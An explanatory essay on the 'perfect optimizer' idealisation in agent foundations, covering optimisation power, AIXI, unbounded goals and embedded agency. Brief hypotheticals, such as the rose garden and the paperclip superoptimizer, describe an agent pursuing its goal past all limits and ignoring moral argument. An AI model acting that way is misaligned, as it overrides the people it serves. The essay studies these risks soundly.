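# The perfect optimizer as an idealised agent

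## What a perfect optimizer is

A perfect optimizer is an imagined agent that receives a goal and immediately brings about whatever outcome best meets it. It makes no mistakes, meets no obstacles and has no competing goals. Like the frictionless surface in physics, it is an idealisation, a deliberately false simplification that makes questions about real things easier to think through. Most of the discussion is in agent foundations, the field that studies in general terms what it is to have goals and act on them. Some of it is also in ethics, economics and the philosophy of science, and many of the writers became interested in the idea through worries about artificial intelligence (AI).

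### The five assumptions

The idealisation combines five assumptions. It helps to keep them apart, because a writer can drop one and keep the others.

1. The goal comes from outside. Someone else supplies it and the agent takes it as given, without asking whether it is wise or whether the person who set it meant something slightly different.
2. The agent knows every fact and every logical consequence of the facts. A person can know all the rules of chess and still not know whether White can force a win. The perfect optimizer knows both.
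3. It can bring about any possible outcome directly, with no tools, helpers or intermediate steps.
4. It needs no time, effort or resources.
5. It has no other want, feeling or scruple. Boredom, pity, pride and the fear of its own destruction are all absent, unless the goal itself happens to call for them.

Suppose the goal is to have as many roses as possible in a garden. A human gardener stops when she runs out of money, her back hurts, or she remembers that her husband likes his vegetable patch. The assumptions remove all of these reasons to stop. The perfect optimizer fills the whole garden with roses, including the vegetable patch and the paths, because its goal is only to maximize the number of roses.

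Several writers have described the idea under different names. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI whose essays shaped much of this discussion, described an imaginary wish-granting device called the Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Muehlhauser and Helm used the names Golem Genie and "machine superoptimizer" in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). Theorists also speak of an unbounded agent, defined as if computing power were unlimited. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent that maximises expected reward.

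The five assumptions above describe an extreme case. These figures resemble it, but most do not meet every assumption. The Outcome Pump breaks down if its owner asks for something too improbable. AIXI does not begin with every fact and has to learn about its surroundings from what it observes. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a wiki page on the theory of agents, notes that an agent can be ideal in some respects and not in others, so there will probably be no single ideal agent.

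### Why "optimizer" and not "intelligence"

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent" machine, and later authors settled on "superintelligence" for very capable machines. Muehlhauser and Helm dropped both words, mainly because people associate intelligence with human virtues, but also because psychologists have many competing definitions of it and have quarrelled over them bitterly.

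Muehlhauser and Helm cite survey research, most of it from the 1950s to the 1980s, on what ordinary people mean by an intelligent person. Respondents expected such a person to be clever and analytically skilled, but also careful, socially competent and energetic, and they did not expect dishonesty, apathy or unreliability. Chinese respondents emphasised modesty and perseverance, and African respondents emphasised social skill, but the traits people associated with intelligence were almost always good ones. Muehlhauser and Helm suspect the cause is the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing by the feeling it arouses. People like intelligence, so they credit intelligent people with other qualities they like.

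Specialists can make the same inference. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might turn out more moral than people, citing as partial evidence that criminality falls as IQ rises in humans. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that whatever causes this pattern, whether the structure of human brains or human societies, need not be present in a machine.

Their replacement starts from AI researcher Shane Legg's informal definition of intelligence as the ability to fulfil goals optimally in a wide variety of environments. This definition applies equally well to people, animals and machines, and does not include honesty. A machine superoptimizer whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips will be very good at making them, but that ability does not imply that it is conscious or truthful, or that it will ever decide it has made enough or yield to a moral argument.

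The new word does not imply any moral qualities, so anyone who expects a capable machine to have them must give a reason. But leaving honesty out of the definition does not show that capable machines will be dishonest, any more than leaving weight out of the definition of height shows that tall people are thin. Hall could accept the new word and still argue that capability and honesty tend to occur together.

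### Preferences, utilities and goals

The simplest way to define "the best outcome" more exactly is with a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better and allows ties. Someone thinking about dinner may rank curry above soup and soup above toast, and not mind whether she has soup or salad. In an ordering, any two outcomes must be comparable and the ranking must not run in a circle. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives an example of a circle from biology, where one variant of a gene can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. A population going round that loop keeps changing without climbing any ranking, and he declines to describe it as optimising.

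An ordering is useful for predicting outcomes. A chess player facing Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not have predicted its moves, but could have predicted with some confidence that it would win. Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is to call a process "optimizing" when its goals are a better guide to what will happen than its inner workings are. Anyone who knows a perfect optimizer's ordering and which outcomes are possible knows the result, provided there is a single best outcome.

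A utility function u gives each outcome a number, so that outcome x is at least as good as outcome y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). Suppose a diner's utility is 10 for curry, 6 for soup and 0 for toast. If she can be certain of getting whichever she chooses, only the ranking matters, but the sizes of the numbers can matter when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose the curry house may be closed, so that going out gives her an even chance of curry or, on returning home, toast, while staying in guarantees soup. Expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, so going out has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Soup is worth 6, so she should stay in. If soup were worth 3, the ranking would be the same, but she should go out.

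Yudkowsky points out that judging choices with uncertain results takes a utility function as well as a ranking of outcomes. A perfect optimizer would need only the ranking, because it never has to gamble. It knows, for example, whether a curry house is open, and could open it if not. Utility functions are still relevant because most of the agents people want to compare with it do face uncertainty.

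A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental aim is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. For example, a man might save money to buy a bigger house so that his daughters can stop sharing a bedroom and be happier. Their happiness may be a final goal, but saving is an instrumental aim, and he would lose interest in it if an aunt left him a bigger house. The word "good" blurs the difference because it is used for both, as in a good savings rate and a good life.

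An observer can sometimes recognise instrumental success without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space, with flexible superconducting cables that carry large currents. An observer could see that the cables are an excellent way to move electricity without knowing what the electricity is for.

Strictly speaking, a perfect optimizer has no instrumental aims. It brings about outcomes directly, so it has no use for savings accounts, cables or anything else that is only a means. If a wish-granting being in a story first gathers materials or removes people who might interfere, it lacks this direct power, even if it is far stronger than any human.

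### What kind of simplification this is

Galileo reasoned that a perfectly round ball on a perfectly smooth, level plane would keep rolling, since nothing would slow it down. No such plane exists, but the reasoning is still useful because it separates the ball's motion from friction. A physicist who understands the motion can add friction afterwards.

Michael Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, likewise calls idealisations "strategic falsehoods". He separates them from errors, lies and hypotheses, which a scientist would withdraw on finding them false, whereas everyone knows from the start that an idealisation is false. He adds that an idealisation normally involves some kind of perfection, often a quantity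 set to zero or infinity. The perfect optimizer fits this description closely, because the resources used in acting and the number of competing wants are both zero, and knowledge and power have no limit.

Some simplifications only leave things out. A model of the planets that gives their positions but not their colour contains nothing false about colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* contrasts this kind of omission with distortion, such as the economist's assumption that people are omniscient. A theorist who did not mention an agent's scruples would be leaving something out. Claiming that the agent has none is a stronger step, and claiming that it knows everything is stronger still. The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to idealisation in political philosophy on similar grounds, arguing that theorists add too much "that is false of human agents".

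Weisberg's three kinds of idealization differ in the purpose of the distortion. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) describes them.

- Galilean idealisation simplifies a problem that is too hard to calculate. The aim is still a fully accurate account, and the distortions should go as methods improve.
- Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference to the thing under study. One standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, assumes that gas molecules never collide with one another. They do, but at low pressure the collisions do not affect the result, so there is no reason to put them back.
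- Multiple-models idealisation uses several incompatible models side by side, because no single one does every job. The US National Weather Service forecasts with three.

Rohwer and Rice add a fourth kind, for models that are not meant to represent any actual system. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game from biology, in which imaginary animals in an infinitely large population either fight over food or back down. The game shows that restraint could evolve through selection among individuals alone, but not that restraint evolved this way in deer or any other species.

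The perfect optimizer could belong under any of these headings. It is a Galilean idealisation if a theorist leaves out an agent's limits for convenience and means to restore them later. It is a minimalist one if she thinks only the goal matters to her question. If she wants only to show that great capability and a terrible result could go together, her agent is closer to the Hawk-Dove game. Each use needs a different defence. A theorist who uses the Galilean version should explain what changes when the limits return, though the explanation may not need to be complete. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, using cases from physics, that scientists can check an idealisation without reversing every step of it.

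Applying conclusions about the ideal case to real ones also requires that the real cases approach the ideal in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a condition due to the philosopher Ronald Laymon: the closer a system's properties come to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour. The frictionless plane meets this condition, because a ball rolls further as the surface is made smoother. The standard theory of boiling and freezing does not, because a perfectly sharp transition appears only for infinitely many particles, and any finite number, however large, gives a smooth change. The definition of a perfect optimizer cannot settle whether agents meet the condition as they gain knowledge and power.

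### Laplace's demon and economic man

Laplace's demon is an older imaginary figure that matches the perfect optimizer in knowledge but has no goal and no power to act. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace (1814) imagined an intelligence that grasps, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and is vast enough to analyse them. The whole future and past would be certain to it. Laplace didn't need to give it a goal or the power to act, since his subject was whether the present state of the world fixes the next. Two demons in the same universe would foresee the same future, whereas two perfect optimizers with different goals would try to bring about different ones.

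Economic man has a goal and acts on it. John Stuart Mill described him in 1836, in a passage that Mäki quotes, as a being who desires wealth and can judge which means will obtain it. Mill left him two other motives, a dislike of work and a taste for luxuries now, and set aside the rest of human nature. He did not think that people were really like this. On Mäki's reading, his claim was that in economic affairs the remaining motives are weak enough to neglect, and that claim might be true even though the portrait is false. (The economist Amartya Sen later attacked the figure as too thin an account of human motives.)

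The consumer in economics textbooks chooses the collection of goods x with the highest utility u(x) among those he can afford. A student with £40 for the week's food, for example, picks the combination of meals she likes best for that money. Her choice depends on prices as well as her tastes, so if rice becomes more expensive she may buy more bread without liking bread any better. The perfect optimizer faces no prices and is limited only by what is possible, so the outcomes it brings about reflect its goal far more directly than a shopper's purchases reflect her tastes.

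### Three views of what it is good for

Mäki warns that people often misjudge an idealisation because they mistake its purpose. Much of the disagreement about the perfect optimizer is about which purposes it can serve.

Some writers use the perfect optimizer to test goals and designs. They state a goal, suppose that an agent fulfils it exactly, and look at the result. If the result is dreadful, the fault must lie in the goal, because the agent makes no errors and has no motives of its own.

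Others think the perfect optimizer is a limit that a mind's behavior approaches as the mind becomes better at getting what it wants. They therefore use the ideal to predict how minds much more capable than humans would behave, including minds that nobody has built yet.

Critics argue that the perfect optimizer is a poor guide to any mind that could exist, because it lacks the limits on time, memory and knowledge that all real minds have. They think these limits, and perhaps feelings and scruples too, shape how a mind works from the start.

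## How perfect goal achievement is defined, and where the definition fails

All three views assume that "achieving a goal perfectly" has a clear meaning. In a small problem it does, because the outcomes can be ranked and the perfect optimizer brings about the highest-ranked one. But theorists have difficulty measuring achievement and defining the best agent that lacks complete knowledge. Some goals also have no highest-ranked outcome.

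### Measuring success in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a measure, optimisation power, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering and a count of the possible outcomes:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. That share is half at 1 bit and about one in a million at 20 bits.

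A room with ten two-way switches can be in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A perfect optimizer in this room scores differently depending on the goal someone gives it.

| Goal | States that meet it | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 is on | 512 | 1 bit |
| Eight named switches are each in a stated position | 4 | 8 bits |
| All ten switches are on | 1 | 10 bits |

The agent is the same in every row. A toddler who can reach switch 1 also scores 1 bit for turning it on, and the perfect optimizer cannot score higher, because no outcome is better than the switch being on.

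Goals can also have degrees. If the aim is to have as many of the ten switches on as possible, reaching nine counts as about 6.5 bits, because only 11 of the 1,024 states are at least as good (the ten with nine switches on and the one with all ten). Reaching five counts as only 0.7 bits, because 638 states are at least as good.

Counting states treats them all as equally likely, which they may not be. Yudkowsky allows for this by weighting each outcome by how probable it would be if nobody were trying to achieve anything. If a stiff spring keeps switch 1 off fifteen-sixteenths of the time, getting it on is worth 4 bits. If the spring instead keeps the switch on for that same fraction of the time, the same result is worth less than a tenth of a bit. The highest possible score therefore depends on the goal and the baseline probabilities as well as the agent, so "perfect" does not correspond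 to any fixed number of bits.

One reader of the post complained that the figure seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Another pointed out that an optimizer that climbs the only hill in a landscape can get the same score as one that finds the highest of many peaks in a landscape of the same size, although the second task seems harder. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring the size of the target and not the effort of reaching it. A problem that is easy for one kind of mind can be very difficult for another, so effort would have to be measured separately for each.

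The preference ordering also can't be derived from the outcome. Any sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so a mind that wanted exactly the sequence that came up would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore allows the claim that a mind wanted an outcome only if it shortens the overall description of what happens. Here it doesn't, because stating what the mind wanted requires spelling out the whole sequence.

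Another reader pointed out that a high score can be evidence that no very powerful optimizer was present. Finding nine of the ten switches on is good evidence that somebody has been turning them on, but it also rules out a perfect optimizer with the goal of turning on all ten, which would not have missed one.

### Dividing by zero

Yudkowsky did not think that bits alone measured intelligence. When a reader remarked that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely things, he agreed that this ability was different from intelligence, which he defined at the end of his post as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

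The obvious way to include efficiency is to divide optimisation power by the resources used. If two robots each set eight switches correctly, one that uses 2 units of energy scores 4 bits per unit, and one that uses 16 scores half a bit per unit. The perfect optimizer uses no energy, so its score is 8 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

A ratio of this kind can compare agents that use resources, but it does not apply to an agent that uses none. The ratio grows without limit as the resources shrink, which suggests giving the perfect optimizer an infinite score. But an agent that could do nothing except turn on switch 1 without using any resources would then get the same score.

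A physical agent cannot achieve a goal without side effects. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved, with nobody knowing which way it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of disorder, and by the second law of thermodynamics at least as much must appear elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. People accept this because they care about the world and not about the photon. An agent that cared equally about every detail of the universe, including the waste heat, could never make things better by its own ranking. An optimizer that created no disorder elsewhere would break the second law, but like a frictionless plane, it is physically impossible without being contradictory.

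### Attempts at a better measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) compares several ways to improve on counting outcomes. The smallest change is to weight outcomes by their default probability, as in the spring example, and to score an action with uncertain results by the average over its possible results.

The measure therefore depends heavily on the default. One commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default must make tacos rarer in the desert. But working out how much rarer is nearly the same as working out how hard the task is, which is what the measure was meant to capture.

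An ordering also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The diner from the previous section prefers curry to soup and soup to toast. Soup is the second best of three outcomes, so it scores 0.58 bits whether she likes it almost as much as curry or barely more than toast. Two proposals use utilities to fix this, but each has a flaw.

- One measures every utility from the worst outcome upwards, and asks what fraction of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result depends heavily on which outcome is the worst. Someone can change the score by adding an imaginary disaster to the list, even if it has no chance of happening.
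- The other comes from John Wentworth, who showed how to turn a utility function into a probability distribution that makes better outcomes more likely. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to making the world match that distribution as closely as possible, in a sense that can be expressed in bits. The difficulty is that one extra unit of utility always equals one extra bit, and the size of a unit is arbitrary. Utilities of 10, 6 and 0 describe the same diner as 100, 60 and 0, yet curry beats soup by 4 bits on one scale and 40 on the other.

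The article ends without a measure that avoids both flaws. This matters more for comparing ordinary agents than for defining a perfect optimizer, which reaches the top of the ordering by assumption and so can be defined without a numerical measure.

Even "reaches the top" is slightly ambiguous. Dovetail points out that an ideal process might be one that ends at the top, one that climbs there from the very bottom, or one that does so in the shortest time. By the first meaning, a stone lying in the room achieves the goal if switch 1 was already on. The definition can exclude the stone by requiring the agent to succeed from every possible starting state, and the five assumptions already imply that a perfect optimizer would.

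### AIXI: the best agent that has to learn

Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI has to learn about its surroundings and find out from rewards which results count as good.

AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. In cycle k, with the last cycle numbered m, it chooses its action by this formula, where the brackets straight after "max" and "Σ" show what they range over:

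aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easier to read from right to left.

- q is a computer program that might describe the world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is a universal machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the series of observations and rewards that q produces when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₘ.
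- 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of the program. The sum adds up the weights of all the programs that produce a given series, which must include everything the agent has seen so far.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating Σ and max signs represent planning. The agent averages over what it might see after each action, and assumes that it will choose the best action in every later cycle.
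- "arg max" picks out the action aₖ for which the final total is highest.

Suppose only two programs were possible. One is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing a left-hand button. The other is 5 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing a right-hand button. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter program is four times as likely. Pressing left has an expected reward of 0.8 and pressing right 0.2, so the agent presses left. If it gets no reward, the shorter program predicted wrongly, so the agent eliminates it and presses right from then on. AIXI starts with every possible program and, as Hutter (2012) describes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, learns in the same way, by eliminating programs that are inconsistent with its experience.

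Each additional bit halves a program's weight, so simple worlds begin with much more weight than complicated ones. This is a precise form of the advice to prefer simple explanations. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence uses the same weights to average the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, later used AIXI in an argument about whether great capability needs moral goals.

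No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to search infinitely many candidate environments (*Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2022). Another reason is that there is no general method for telling whether a long-running program will ever produce an answer.

In 2012, Hutter thought that a computer could at least make a series of guesses about AIXI's action that would eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody could be sure when it had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that this is impossible in general. It also shows that the guesses do settle for an agent that accepts any action within a small margin ε of the best, because that agent doesn't have to tell an exact tie between two actions from a tiny difference.

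### The choice of universal machine

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would have a further problem, because it measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the language. Sorting a list of names might take one line in one language and a page in another, and U in effect fixes the language AIXI uses. If the choice of U makes a large difference, then U is an adjustable parameter, although Hutter described AIXI in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a theory "without adjustable parameters".

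The choice of universal Turing machine matters little for an agent that only predicts, because it changes the number of mistakes the agent makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that nothing similar holds for AIXI, because an agent that acts can avoid ever finding out that it is wrong.

Their main example is what they call a dogmatic prior. For any computable policy π (a rule for what to do in each situation), however foolish, there is a universal machine that gives a very large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows π, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it departs from π. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. While the agent follows π, it sees what it would see in a normal world, so its experience never lowers the probability of the punishing one. The agent calculates that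 departing from π is worth less than a small number ε, so it follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so.

With this prior, AIXI can perform very poorly. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets every third one right. AIXI then earns an average of 1/3, while someone guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI using one machine can score arbitrarily close to the worst possible score when measured with another. They also show that, measured with a certain machine, an agent that does nothing is almost as intelligent as any agent could be. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

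One response is to allow only natural machines and exclude those designed to cause trouble, but nobody has yet found a satisfactory definition of "natural". A theorist could require that U have a short translation into some ordinary reference machine, but would then have to choose that machine. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily each could simulate the others, and showed that this method gives no answer.

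Another response is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed such an agent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a method called Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its candidate worlds at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if that world were real. But Leike and Hutter note that Lattimore's agent sometimes has to do things it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

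None of this affects the perfect optimizer, because it already knows what world it is in. But without the assumption of complete knowledge, even if the rest of the definition stays the same, which agent is best depends partly on what the agent believed before it had seen anything.

Leike and Hutter's proofs also imply that, for a fixed universal machine, there is no best computable agent. No computable agent can match AIXI's score, but computable agents can come as close to it as one likes, for instance by memorising what AIXI would do for enough cycles, so for every computable agent there is a better one. Dovetail had suggested that this might be so, comparing it to the lack of a greatest fraction below π. One can still define the best agent for a particular machine with limited time and memory, an idea known as bounded optimality.

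### Goals with no best outcome

The same thing can happen with outcomes. In *The Number Choosing Game*, a player names any finite number and receives that much utility. Whatever number she names, she would have done better to add 1. The game therefore has no best outcome, which is what a perfect optimizer would have to bring about.

The philosopher John Pollock gave an earlier example in 1983, which Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. Unlike ordinary wine, which improves for some years and then spoils, a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. There is no right time to drink it because waiting another year would always be better, but someone who always waits never drinks it.

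An upper limit on utility is not quite enough for the perfect optimizer, which needs a maximum that some available outcome reaches. In one version of the game, the player may name any number below 100, but not 100 itself. Utility is then bounded, but there is no best choice, because 99 is worse than 99.9, which is worse than 99.99, and so on. If the rules allowed 100, the perfect optimizer would name it.

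A limited player may be better off than a perfect one. A human playing the number game needs time to say the digits and might die before she finishes, so at some point she should stop. Someone with a bottle of EverBetter Wine and thirty years to live should wait about thirty years to drink it. In both cases, limited time creates a best choice. The perfect optimizer has no such limit, so it has no best point at which to stop.

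Another example is a gamble in which the player starts with 100 units of utility, and each coin flip triples her total if it lands heads and wipes it out if it lands tails. Every flip raises her expected utility by half, but if she keeps flipping forever she is practically certain to lose everything. An agent with complete knowledge avoids this by foreseeing the first tails and stopping just before it. But if the agent also has unlimited power, it can make the coin land heads as many times as it likes, and the problem returns because there is again no largest number.

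### Is nearly the best good enough?

Philosophers disagree about what a rational agent should do when there is always a better option. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, imagines a genie who offers an agent any degree of well-being it names. The agent knows all its options and how they rank, so ignorance cannot excuse its choice. Roy Sorensen argues that any choice is irrational because there is no best option. Pollock, David Schmidtz, Michael Slote and Bruce Langtry think it is rational to choose some arbitrarily high degree.

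The second position works well in the game with numbers below 100. A player who names 99.99 loses less than 0.01 compared with any other allowed number. Accepting a small shortfall in this way also made AIXI easier to approximate. In the original game, though, no number is close to the best, because even a player who names a trillion could have named a number larger by any amount.

*Consequences of the Non-Existence of Perfect Theoretical Rationality*, by the same author, develops the objection. If any stopping point is acceptable, then so are 999 and 1. If only "reasonably large" numbers are acceptable, somebody has to decide what is reasonable. The author then supposes that the utility relieves other people's suffering. The player names an enormous number, then learns of a planet full of tortured people whom she would have saved by naming a slightly larger one. It would be odd to tell them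 that her choice was perfect.

One commenter compared the game to linear programming, a method for finding the largest value of a quantity under given constraints. Linear programming software sometimes reports that a problem is unbounded, which isn't considered a fault in the software. The commenter argued that the perfect optimizer should likewise report that the request has no answer. The author replied that it still has to name a number. Both seem to be right, since reporting that there is no best outcome correctly answers a question, but a perfect optimizer is supposed to deliver an outcome.

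The remaining reply is to restrict the class of problems. *Consequences* accepts that a perfectly rational agent exists whenever there is a finite number of options, each with a finite utility. The ten-switch room meets this condition for any goal, since at least one of its 1,024 states must rank highest. Anyone who uses the perfect optimizer for a goal such as "as much happiness as possible" needs to show that there is a maximum possible amount of happiness.

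The options also have to be complete outcomes. Pollock, in *Against Optimality*, considers an office robot that can deliver a document to either of two offices. Office 1 is easier to reach, so going there looks like the better plan. But going to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than just going to office 1, and going to office 1 and then recharging is better than both. Pollock argues that because one can nearly always add another useful errand, there is usually no best plan among those that cover only part of what the robot will do.

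Plans that cover the whole of an agent's future cannot be extended in this way. Pollock rejects them for real agents because they are far too large. If an agent distinguishes just 300 yes-or-no facts about its situation, it has to plan for 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible situations. For comparison, he cites an estimate of 10⁷⁸ particles in the universe. The size of these plans is not a problem for a perfect optimizer, which can consider every situation without using any time or effort.

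### Two perfect optimizers

Suppose the room with ten switches contains two perfect optimizers, one that wants switch 1 on and one that wants it off. By definition each gets what it wants, so the switch must be both on and off. This is impossible, so the two optimizers cannot both exist, though either could exist alone. The old puzzle of the unstoppable force and the immovable object, which a commenter on *The Number Choosing Game* mentioned, has a similar answer.

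This happens only if their goals conflict. If one optimizer cares only about switch 1 and the other only about switch 2, both can succeed. Optimizers with conflicting goals can agree on a compromise if each prefers it to a fight, but then neither achieves its best outcome.

The problem remains even if an outcome counts as possible for one optimizer only when the other does not prevent it. Whether the other prevents it depends on what the first does, and the definition does not specify which of two equally powerful agents gives way. A theorist can specify which agent wins, in which case only the winner is a perfect optimizer, or assume that no two perfect optimizers have conflicting goals. That assumption is harmless when testing a single wish, but it makes the idea much less useful for questions about rivalry, bargaining or war.

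### A problem for every agent

The next argument doesn't assume unlimited power and is only about whether an agent could always make the best choice. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a game in which two players each name a whole number of dollars, at least 1. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

One possible player is a rock with "$9" painted on it. The rock's move is always 9, so the best reply to it is 1. Any agent X can be matched against this rock.

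- If X always names 1, let X play against a copy of itself. The copies share at most $10, so by symmetry X averages no more than $5. The rock would have done better in X's place, because X gives in to it and it gets $9.
- If X sometimes names more than 1, those games earn it nothing, and it averages less than $1 against the rock. A rock with "$1" painted on it would have got $1 every time.

For any player X, there is a game in which some other, very simple player does better. The "LDT" in the paper's title stands for logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent should choose as if it were deciding what every copy of its reasoning will do. Its supporters had hoped that an agent following it would never have reason to wish it followed a different theory.

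They replied that the game is unfair. In a fair problem, an agent's payoff depends on what it chooses, not on how it came to choose it. X gives $9 to a rock, but may refuse to give it to a clever agent that has decided to imitate a rock. One commenter gave the plainer example of a game that pays $100 to anyone who has never used logical decision theory and nothing to anyone who has. Someone who has already used the theory can't win that game by any method of choosing.

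The author answers that playing against one's own copy is a reasonable problem, so calling it unfair doesn't excuse a theory that does badly there. This has some force, but it is odd to compare the copies with the rock. Copies that get $5 each have done as well as two matching players can, while the rock gets $9 only because it isn't playing against another rock, in which case both would get nothing.

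Leike and Hutter reached a more general version of the conclusion. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI's policy is Pareto optimal, but he and Leike later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments. This is because, for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival at the first point where they differ. For example, sitting still is the best policy in an environment that punishes movement.

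An agent can therefore be the best in every environment only if someone restricts the list of environments. Restricting it to fair problems is reasonable for many purposes, but "perfect" then means "perfect at fair problems". The perfect optimizer with all five assumptions avoids this difficulty because it can bring about whichever possible outcome it prefers, so it does not have to name a number and hope for a good result.

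### An agent inside its world

So far the agent has stood outside the thing it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates such an agent with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and she has to reason about her own decisions as well as her surroundings.

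Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic", and AIXI is their main example. AIXI considers only computable worlds but is not itself computable, so none of the worlds it considers can contain it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent in the ways people had claimed. They focus on a variant that tries to predict its own actions as well as its observations.

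The first difficulty is limited memory. If the agent's memory consists of three of the ten switches in the room, it has eight possible states, while the other seven switches have 128. The memory cannot hold a full description of the rest of the room, let alone of the whole room including itself. Emmy is also smaller than the world that contains her, so she cannot store a detailed model of all of it. This makes the assumption that the perfect optimizer knows every fact very hard to satisfy, unless the world is repetitive enough for a short description to cover it.

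Complete self-knowledge also makes it difficult for an agent to compare its options. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. To choose, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one. But if it already knows that it will take the $10, it gives taking the $5 a probability of zero. The usual way of calculating an action's expected result divides by the action's probability, so the result of taking the $5 is undefined.

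An agent that relies on logical proof can do worse by taking the $5. Suppose it looks for proofs about the results of its actions and proves that "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It then takes the $5. This makes the statement true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false.

By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement itself. The agent can prove exactly that about the statement above. If it searches for long enough, and acts on this kind of circular proof when it finds one, it will find the proof and take the smaller note, and thinking for longer will not correct the mistake.

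Making the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do may not help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it imagines being broken at the time, which is a poor reason for always turning left. A more promising remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, so that it learns what each one leads to. But such an agent will sometimes take the $5 on purpose, so it is only nearly optimal.

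A theorist can keep the perfect optimizer consistent by leaving it outside the world, as Alexei is outside his game. It can then look over the possible worlds and pick one without first having to know anything about its own choice. Nothing anyone could build would be outside the world in this way. Demski and Garrabrant feel that AIXI lets them understand how Alexei works, and they would like to understand Emmy, who is part of her world, equally well.

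## The view that it is a test for goals and designs

On one view, the perfect optimizer is meant as a way to find out what a goal contains, not as a forecast. It can serve this purpose because only the goal can affect the result.

A solicitor does something similar when she reads a draft contract as if the other party will exploit every word of it. Even if her client is selling a boat to his sister, who would never do that, this reading can reveal a clause that lets the buyer keep both the boat and the money. The solicitor will correct the clause without thinking any worse of the sister.

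Several of the difficulties in the previous section matter less for this use. The test doesn't require a perfect optimizer to exist, so it doesn't matter that no physical agent could avoid producing waste heat or hold a full model of itself. Two perfect optimizers with conflicting goals cannot both exist, but a tester only needs to imagine one at a time. If a goal has no best outcome, that is a fault in the goal and worth finding out.

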